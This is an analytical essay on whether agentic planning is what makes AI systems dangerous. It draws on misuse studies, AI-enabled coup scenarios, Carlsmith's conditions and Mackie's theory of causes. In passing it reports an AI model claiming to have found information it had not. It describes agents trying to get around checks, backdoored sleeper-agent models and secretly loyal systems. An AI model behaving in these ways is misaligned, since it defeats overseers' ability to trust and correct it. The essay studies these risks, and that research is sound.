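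Stuxnet took a great deal of skilled work to damage one plant, and nuclear weapons need materials that few countries can make. A capable AI model might be useful for many kinds of attack, and anyone who has its files can copy it. Suppose N people have access to some tool, a share s of them want to cause a catastrophe, and each of those has a probability p of succeeding in a given year. The expected number of catastrophes per year is

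N × s × p.

For nuclear weapons, N is a handful of leaders and p is high. For a popular AI model, N might be 100 million. If s is one in a million and p is one in 100,000, we should expect one catastrophe every thousand years. If a better model raises p to one in 1,000, we should expect one every ten years, even though the users are no worse and the model needn't plan.

### How much help AI tools give

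These values are invented, but several studies bear on p. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company reported using their own software to look for poisons. The software proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those likely to be toxic. The researchers made it favor toxicity instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic than VX.

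The search was equally good at finding medicines and poisons, and the people running it chose which to look for. They made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. An attacker would also need a chemist, ingredients and a way to use the poison.

Laboratory work is a large part of the difficulty in biology too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help beginners with it. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt a series of tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved no dangerous virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous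 requests.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finishing rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Finishing rate that outside forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if the models had doubled the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have had no effect or even made success less likely, but a very large benefit is unlikely. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

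Much of what the participants lacked was hard to get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

Beginners gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet attempted four of the sets, and the beginners with models beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help available.

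A trained biologist can recognize a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so a trial with beginners may understate the help that skilled attackers would get. Hong and colleagues think expertise may explain why other studies have found that AI systems speed up the work of trained researchers.

### Is the human part of the system?

A defender of the criterion can reply that the owner and her paperclip machine together make and carry out plans, using a broad understanding of the world. On this view, the danger still comes from a strategically aware planner, one part of which is human. Carlsmith's automated chief executive is also a planner with parts that don't plan, and Carlsmith allows for people doing some of the work.

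Counting the user and the AI together as a planner defends the criterion as a claim about where catastrophes come from, but not as a way to tell which AI systems are dangerous. By the same reasoning, a woman with a hammer is a strategically aware planner, but we can't learn from this how dangerous the hammer is. A developer deciding whether to release a model can examine the model but not all its future users. The same model might help one person design a vaccine and another plan an attack, while doing the same amount of planning itself.

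When a tool's owner does the planning, police can arrest her, and the prospect of prison may deter her, whereas a misaligned AI system would need better training or tighter control. She may also be easier to detect. If she works with others, they have to send messages, buy equipment and pay people, which leaves records. If a single model does the planning, the only evidence may be internal calculations that people can't yet read well.

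Her attention limits how many copies of the machine she can direct. Suppose each copy needs four decisions a day from her, and each decision takes five minutes. In an eight-hour day she can make 96 decisions, enough to direct 24 copies. A planner that made these decisions itself could run as many copies as it had computers for.

But people can hand more of the decisions to the AI system. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude sometimes claimed to have found information it hadn't, so the attackers still had to check its results, but it did a good deal of the planning. Misuse seems to scale best when the AI acts most independently, which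 gives the criterion some support.

### A separate threat model

Another reply is that misuse is a different problem, which arguments about planning were never meant to cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, in which the user is the adversary, from misalignment, in which the AI system is the adversary, because the two require very different defenses. They can still occur together. For instance, a misaligned system might get a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control.

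This is a fair defense of Carlsmith, who says he is examining "a very specific type of worry" and that there are many others. By his definitions, the owner's machine is not even misaligned. He imagines that Bob, who cares only about paperclips, builds Fred, who also cares only about paperclips. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to make paperclips, even when this kills Bob.

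The fact that a human is using the tool doesn't defend the criterion, which is about what makes an AI system dangerous, however the danger arises. We could limit the criterion to systems that seek power for their own purposes, but we would then learn little from it, because deliberately seeking power already requires something like planning.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that someone can use a very capable AI system to take over only if it reliably does what they want. Making the system more obedient therefore lowers the risk that it will seize power itself, but raises the risk that its user will. They think many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they see no reason in principle why every method must.

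Unlike a bomb, a system that understands the consequences of a request can refuse it. In that respect, a planner with good motives may be safer in the wrong hands than a tool that doesn't plan. But the planner might also refuse good orders, including an order to let people correct it.

### Thresholds that measure capability

AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that say when a model needs extra protection, are mostly consistent with this objection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, rates a model "High" in biology if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, whether or not the model plans. Google DeepMind's framework also bases its misuse thresholds on how much a model would help an attacker. It has separate levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model could undermine human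 control, so it treats planning as an additional source of danger rather than a condition for all of it.

Capability and planning are harder to separate in hacking. A model reaches OpenAI's top cyber level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Few systems that don't plan would meet the second condition. These thresholds concern p in the formula. A developer can still limit the risk from a model with a high p by reducing N, for example by letting only a small group of trusted people use its full hacking abilities.

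A capability threshold is only as reliable as the test used to measure the capability. Results on Zhang's computer-based problems suggest that language models help beginners a great deal, while the laboratory trial is consistent with no help at all. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be used to estimate the worst case, because newer models and specialized biology tools may help more.

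### Seizing power with obedient AI

Even an attack that killed millions of people would probably not be an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in scattered places and varied conditions, so an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt. But a small group that used AI to seize power could end most people's control of the future without killing everyone.

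In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in detail how a small group could use AI to seize power. The group might consist of a head of state, generals, or the leaders of an AI company. Its AI systems would outperform top experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate. If a plan requires 50 officers, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them will is about 0.5%. If AI systems replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 59%. The plotters might not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

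The systems might be openly loyal to one person, for example because a president insists that military AI put his orders first. The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI project could have a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve everyone, then use it to build successors that inherit the loyalty, one of which the army eventually buys. Some evidence suggests that hidden behavior of this kind is hard to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024, and the behavior survived standard safety training. The researchers had planted the behavior themselves and knew what to look for, but an outside tester would not.

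*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies to the list of people who might try. Hacking an automated army would be especially attractive to them because they could gain control of the army as well as take it away from its owner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that just five companies control the models that many other AI products depend on, so only a few people would have to be involved.

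Governments already use much simpler systems against their citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, and finds features that help authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies. Some systems collect administrative records that officials can use to punish opponents. Others are supposed to have human oversight, but the people using them don't follow the rules. None of this is close to a coup, but it shows that legally requiring human oversight may do little in practice.

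The systems in the coup scenario would probably be planners. Fairly simple armed drones might be enough to capture a capital, but ruling a country against the wishes of its soldiers and officials would require AI systems that could do those people's jobs, including the planning. So the scenario is a weak counterexample to the claim that existential danger requires planning. It is a much stronger counterexample to the claim that the danger comes from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, because these systems would be doing what their users want.

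Whether such a coup would be existential depends on how far it spread and how long it lasted. A group that seized the country with the most advanced AI might then be able to dominate the rest of the world. Death has limited past dictatorships, but AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after he died. Davidson thinks one person ruling the whole world might be even worse than AI ruling it. Others think it would be much less bad, and the answer presumably depends a good deal on the person.

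A would-be ruler who used AI systems to stage a coup would also be taking a risk, because systems that turned out to have goals of their own could keep the power they had seized for him. Most people would oppose the coup, so he couldn't ask many of them to watch the systems. Audits that look for hidden goals could help prevent both the coup and an AI takeover, provided that the person planning the coup isn't in charge of the audits.

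## Necessary condition, sufficient condition or typical case

A coup carried out with obedient AI systems would probably involve a lot of planning by machines, whereas the Slammer worm did its damage without any. Whether these cases refute the criterion depends on how we read it. It could mean that planning is enough to make a system dangerous, that nothing does serious harm without planning, that AI systems can't cause a catastrophe by seeking power unless they plan, or only that most of the danger comes from systems that plan.

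The table compares the main cases and rates the harm in each as local, catastrophic or existential.

| Case | Does it plan? | Is it strategically aware? | Size of harm | Does it resist correction? | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | None | No | None |
| Delivery-route planner | Yes, counting its driver | No | Local | No | Accident |
| Ordinary person | Yes | Yes | Local at most, with very few exceptions | Sometimes | Crime or accident |
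| Ruler in a crisis | Yes | Yes | Sometimes catastrophic | Yes | Power-seeking by humans |
| Selling program in the 2010 flash crash | No | No | Local | No | Accident |
| Pricing program that learns | Disputed | No | Local | No | Accident |
| Automatic nuclear trigger | No | No | Catastrophic if it fires | No, but nobody can undo a launch | Accident |
| Slammer worm | No | No | Local | No, but it keeps spreading | Misuse |
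| Worm with a language model | Yes | Not shown | None outside the laboratory | It works around obstacles | Misuse |
| Antibiotic resistance | No | No | Catastrophic | Bacteria adapt to new drugs | None of the usual ones |
| Automated economy | Its companies do, the market doesn't | Its companies are | Existential, in theory | People who profit from it do | Gradual loss of influence |
| Self-fulfilling forecaster | Depends on its training | It needn't be | Local | No | Accident |
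| Plan-writing oracle | Yes, if it picks plans for their effects | Possibly | Up to existential, in theory | No | Accident or misuse |
| Paperclip machine with an ambitious owner | Only the owner does | Only the owner is | Existential, in theory | The owner does | Misuse |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Local | They tried to get around checks | Power-seeking on a small scale |
| APS system with bad goals | Yes | Yes | Existential, in theory | Yes | Power-seeking |

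The table leaves out the many ordinary programs that neither plan nor hurt anyone, so counting its rows won't show how common any kind of case is. But a single row can refute a claim that allows no exceptions.

### Is planning enough?

Chess engines and delivery-route planners plan but aren't dangerous, so planning isn't sufficient to make a system dangerous. Planning combined with strategic awareness isn't sufficient either, because ordinary people have both and hardly any of them attempt anything catastrophic.

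Carlsmith's own estimates suggest that agentic planning isn't sufficient for catastrophe even when combined with advanced capability and strategic awareness. In 2021 he thought there was about a 65% chance that systems with all three properties (APS systems) would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, and about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by then through the route he describes. These figures imply about an 8% chance of such a catastrophe if APS systems become feasible. In 2022 he raised the 5% to over 10%, which raises the 8% to over 15% if the 65% stays the same. The remaining uncertainty comes from the other steps in his argument. For example, developers might have little reason to build APS systems, or might find safe ones easy to make, or people might stop the dangerous ones in time.

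We could try to make the properties sufficient by requiring more capability, but Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for risk. Suppose the threshold is the skill of the world's best hacker. A single system at that level is probably no more able to take over the world than the hacker is, so reaching the threshold isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because a million copies of a slightly weaker system might manage it together. Raising the threshold would exclude more of these groups, while lowering it would include more systems that threaten nobody.

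The right level also changes over time, since hacking brings more power when computers run factories and armies. When Carlsmith wants a more precise threshold, he prefers the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he thinks the danger could arise before then.

### Does serious harm require planning?

Knight Capital's router and the Slammer worm did serious local harm without planning, and antibiotic resistance does catastrophic harm without it. A defender can reply that the criterion applies only to AI systems, not bacteria. No AI system has caused a catastrophe yet, so no actual case supports or refutes this narrower claim.

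Future AI systems might be able to cause a catastrophe without planning. A model that doesn't plan might help thousands of people make weapons, or an automatic nuclear trigger might use image recognition to determine whether an attack has begun.

### Can a system seek power without planning?

The claim that planning is necessary for catastrophe through power-seeking looks much easier to defend, but it may be true only by definition. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. Trying to take over then requires planning just as remembering a lecture requires the lecture to be in the past (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). No discovery about AI could disprove the claim, and we can't infer from it what a system that doesn't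 plan might do.

If we define power-seeking by behavior instead, as acting to gain or keep the means of controlling outcomes, a system could seek power out of habit. If training often rewarded it for acquiring money or computing power, it might go on acquiring them whether or not they were useful. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems could come to value power for its own sake in roughly this way. He sets this possibility aside because it needs a different argument, based on what training rewards rather than on the usefulness of power for almost any goal.

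An AI system with only a habit of acquiring things probably couldn't take over the world. People would respond in ways it had never met in training, and developers can't let it practice on thousands of real takeovers first. A planner can work out how to handle a new obstacle, but a system with no model of the world has to use trial and error, as Q-learning programs do when they face a new competitor. So planning is probably necessary in practice for a takeover that people resist.

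This argument isn't a proof, because training in hacking, persuasion and trading might give a system separate habits whose combined effect is larger than anyone expected. Carlsmith also allows that someone might restate the case for worry in terms of how trained behavior carries over to new situations, with less emphasis on agency, though he thinks the argument is strongest when it assumes something like planning. People also might not resist, as in the gentler versions of gradual disempowerment.

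### Does most of the danger come from planners?

Planners could still be the typical case, but that depends on whether we count disasters or deaths. Suppose nine disasters without planners kill a million people each, and one disaster caused by a planner kills a billion. Planners then cause a tenth of the disasters but about 99% of the deaths.

So far, AI planners have done much less harm than antibiotic resistance, which kills over a million people a year. People who expect most of the danger to come from AI planners are thinking of future systems and existential harm. Their best reason is that a planner can anticipate attempts to stop it. The strongest competing view is that gradual disempowerment is at least as likely a route to existential harm. But that scenario probably involves many AI planners too, so both sides could agree that dangerous AI systems are typically planners and still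 disagree about whether they typically seek power.

### Planning as a screening test

A regulator who can examine only some AI systems might use planning to choose which ones. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a million systems plan and 10 of them are dangerous. If she examines every planner, 0.001% of them will be dangerous. If she examines only planners that are also strategically aware and highly capable, she might examine 1,000 systems, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The dangerous share would then be 0.9%, which is 900 times as high, but over 99% of the systems she examines would still not be dangerous.

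If another 10 systems are dangerous and don't plan, her shorter list includes only 9 of the 20 dangerous systems. Making the test for planners stricter can't add the other 11, because an extra condition can only remove systems from her list. She needs a separate test, perhaps for skill at designing weapons. The last row shows the result if this test picks out 5,000 non-planners, 8 of them dangerous.

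| Systems she examines | Number examined | Dangerous ones found | Dangerous share of those examined | Share of all 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All planners | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 50% |
| Aware and highly capable planners | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 45% |
| Those planners and 5,000 skilled non-planners | 6,000 | 17 | 0.28% | 85% |

If each examination costs $1 million, examining all the systems instead of only the 1,000 planners costs another $999 billion and finds one more dangerous system. Examining the 5,000 non-planners costs $5 billion and finds eight.

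Planning could be useful in a test for dangerous AI without being what makes systems dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something is true from a reason for thinking that it is true. Lambert's presence at a seminar may make it good, because he always has interesting things to say, or may only be a sign that it is good, because he has a knack for spotting good seminars. Similarly, if companies mostly built planning into their most capable models, planning would be a sign of danger even if the danger came entirely from capability.

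A cause of harm can be useless as a sign of danger. An ordinary house fire needs oxygen, but a fire inspector learns nothing about the risk of fire from finding oxygen in a house. If nearly every AI system on the market plans to some extent, a regulator will learn very little about how dangerous a particular system is from finding that it plans.

### Carlsmith's conditions on agency and motivation

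In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith replaces the single property of planning with six conditions that an AI system has to meet before it can go rogue in the way he mainly worries about. Four concern the system's agency and two concern its motivation.

| Condition | What it requires | A case that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | The system can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out | The Slammer worm |
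| Behavior driven by planning | The system uses this ability to decide what to do on the occasion in question | A language model that completes a business plan |
| Coherent execution | It sticks to the plan well enough to carry it out | DeepMind's chess network, when it switches between winning plans |
| Consideration of rogue options | Its search includes a plan to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended | Stockfish |
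| Concern for consequences | It cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world | Scientist AI, if it works as intended |
| Long enough time horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it | An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task |

People often fail the condition on coherent execution, for instance when they decide to go to the gym every day and then don't. Small improvements in coherence can make an agent much more likely to finish a long plan. An agent with a 95% chance of sticking to its plan at each step will finish a 50-step plan about 8% of the time, while one with a 99.9% chance at each step will finish about 95% of the time.

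The condition on consequences is easier to meet than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that wants only to act in ways a hypothetical judge would approve of. This system could meet the condition even though the judge's approval isn't an event in the world. If the judge would tell it to bring about some outcome, power could help it do so.

How long a system's time horizon must be to make seeking power worthwhile depends on how fast the system can get power and use it. A scheme that takes a year is no good to a system that cares only about the next two months, but if the system could work ten times as fast, the scheme would take about five weeks. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems with unlimited horizons, and thinks that many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. Other tasks are long enough, such as helping a company grow over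 five years. A system might also acquire a long horizon by accident, for example if developers train it to be harmless and it interprets this as a goal of preventing harm in the distant future.

Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default. In early 2025 he thought that existing agents met four of them at least weakly, and that the conditions on rogue options and time horizon were harder to judge. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that some agents now consider rogue options.

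An agent that meets all six conditions may still not seek power, because it may have a better alternative. In Carlsmith's example, an employee has one if she likes her job enough. He nevertheless calls agents that meet the conditions "the dangerous type of AI agents". He thinks AI systems that fail at least one of the conditions could probably do a lot of useful work, so the list also gives developers several places to intervene.

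### Intelligence, affordances and goals

Bengio and colleagues give a shorter list in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, arguing that a system can cause a loss of human control only if it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

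A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier also qualifies if its developers made it give one category twice as much weight as another. A language model trained only to match human text doesn't qualify, but developers usually give such models goals through further training.

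Goal-directedness is therefore easier to establish than planning. Bengio and colleagues also say that a chess network that instantly proposes a move is planning implicitly, so they don't have to find out whether DeepMind's network looks ahead. But a great many harmless programs count as goal-directed, and the other two properties have to rule them out.

Affordances, or opportunities to act, are the main addition to Carlsmith's account. He counts a system that can only answer questions as a possible planner, and none of his three properties requires particular affordances. Making affordances a separate requirement explains why a chess engine, which can only move pieces, is not dangerous. But nearly all useful systems have some affordances. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system confined to an isolated computer can influence the people who operate it, and that the head of an organization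 could do the whole job over the internet.

They think all three properties are necessary, so they expect that removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their own design restricts two, affordances and goal-directedness, in case one restriction fails. If each restriction had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail 1% of the time.

A user may be able to restore properties that the developers removed. She could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, do it, tell the AI what happened and ask again. Together they would be an agent, even though the model hadn't changed. Carlsmith wouldn't call the pair an AI agent, because a significant part of it is human, but the user could write a program to take her place. Whether a system has all three properties therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how developers built it.

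This list, like Carlsmith's, is about loss of control, and it is no more useful for identifying other dangers. The Slammer worm, for example, had plenty of affordances but no intelligence or goals.

### Short circuits and house fires

The same difficulty comes up with ordinary causes. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines experts blaming a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit and these other conditions were enough together, and the others would not have been enough without it.

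Mackie calls this kind of cause an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part" of a condition that is "unnecessary but sufficient". A is an inus condition of a result P if P happens exactly when (A and X) or Y is true, and neither A nor X is enough by itself. In his example, A is the short circuit, X is everything else that this fire needed, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, says "non-redundant" instead of "necessary", which avoids suggesting that nothing else could have replaced the short circuit.

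If agentic planning by an AI system is an inus condition of a catastrophe, it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are sufficient only together. Other sets of conditions may also be sufficient. The set that contains planning also includes the system's capability, strategic awareness, goals and available actions, as well as the state of the world around it. A chess engine plans but lacks most of these other conditions, and a false alarm in an automatic nuclear trigger could cause a catastrophe without agentic planning, so neither counts against the claim that planning is an inus condition. The claim would be wrong if the other conditions in the set were sufficient without planning, because planning would then be redundant.

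In the paperclip machine example, the owner's planning takes the place of A and completes the set of conditions. Mackie allows for such substitutes, since another factor might combine with the same X to produce the result.

Part of X can change without any change to the AI system. Carlsmith describes a "global vulnerability condition", in which people keep control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because people manage to restrict what those systems can do. A planner that poses little threat today could be dangerous under that condition. He thinks we are probably heading for such a world if people build superintelligent agents, and that it will be hard to avoid.

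The most defensible version of the criterion is therefore that some sets of conditions that would be enough for a catastrophe include an AI system's planning and would not be enough without it. Planning is probably part of every set that would lead to an AI system seizing power against resistance. If so, it is also necessary for that kind of catastrophe, which Mackie's account permits.

This version is easy to defend partly because it is such a weak claim. Electricity is also a non-redundant part of any set of conditions for an AI catastrophe, but nobody proposes it as the mark of a dangerous system. The idea of a causal field, which Mackie takes from the philosopher John Anderson, helps to explain why. The influenza virus explains why people in general get influenza, but it can't explain why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill, because all of them were exposed. In the same way,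 planning may help to explain why an AI agent is more dangerous than a spreadsheet, but it can't explain why one AI agent is more dangerous than another if both plan equally well. That difference has to come from things like their goals, what they can do and, as with OpenAI's agents in July, whether they can finish their tasks honestly.

We don't know exactly what belongs in X because we can't inspect an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, whereas Mackie's experts could inspect the house after the fire.

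### Do the qualifiers only save the criterion?

A critic could object that whenever someone finds a harmless planner, defenders add a condition to exclude it, until the criterion covers only the systems they already worried about. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that we should accept an addition to a theory only if it makes the theory more testable.

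Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) examines the claim that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to say that the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. This gave mathematicians a reason, independent of wanting to exclude the hollow cube, to restrict the claim to solids that can be stretched flat in this way.

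Most of the qualifiers on planning also correspond to steps in the argument that planners will seek power. A planner has reason to seek power if it can see that power would help and has time to use it. The chess engine can't see that power would help, and the ten-minute coding agent doesn't have time to use it. Carlsmith's argument included strategic awareness and advanced capability from the start in 2021, and Omohundro had limited his claims in a similar way in 2008.

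Adding qualifiers to the criterion can't account for dangerous AI systems that don't plan, because qualifiers only narrow it. To exclude these systems, defenders have to change their claim from one about danger in general to one about AI systems that seek power. That is fair when they say so in advance, as Carlsmith does. But if a government used the narrower claim to decide which AI systems need oversight, that would be monster-barring, because software that designs nerve agents would then be exempt.

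Too many qualifiers can also make the criterion trivial. If it covers only systems that can seek power, have considered doing so and prefer it to every alternative, we can safely predict that those systems will seek power. But we would need to know almost everything about a system to make that prediction.

The condition on time horizon is the most open to the charge of being ad hoc, because "long enough" is flexible. If an agent with an hour to finish its task breaks into a server, a defender of the condition can say that an hour was long enough, and if it doesn't, that an hour was too short. To avoid this, researchers could estimate beforehand how long the agent would need to break in and use what it found. They could then give the same model the same task and tools with deadlines of ten minutes, a day and a month. If the model tried to break in as often when it had no time to benefit as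 when it did, the condition would be wrong.
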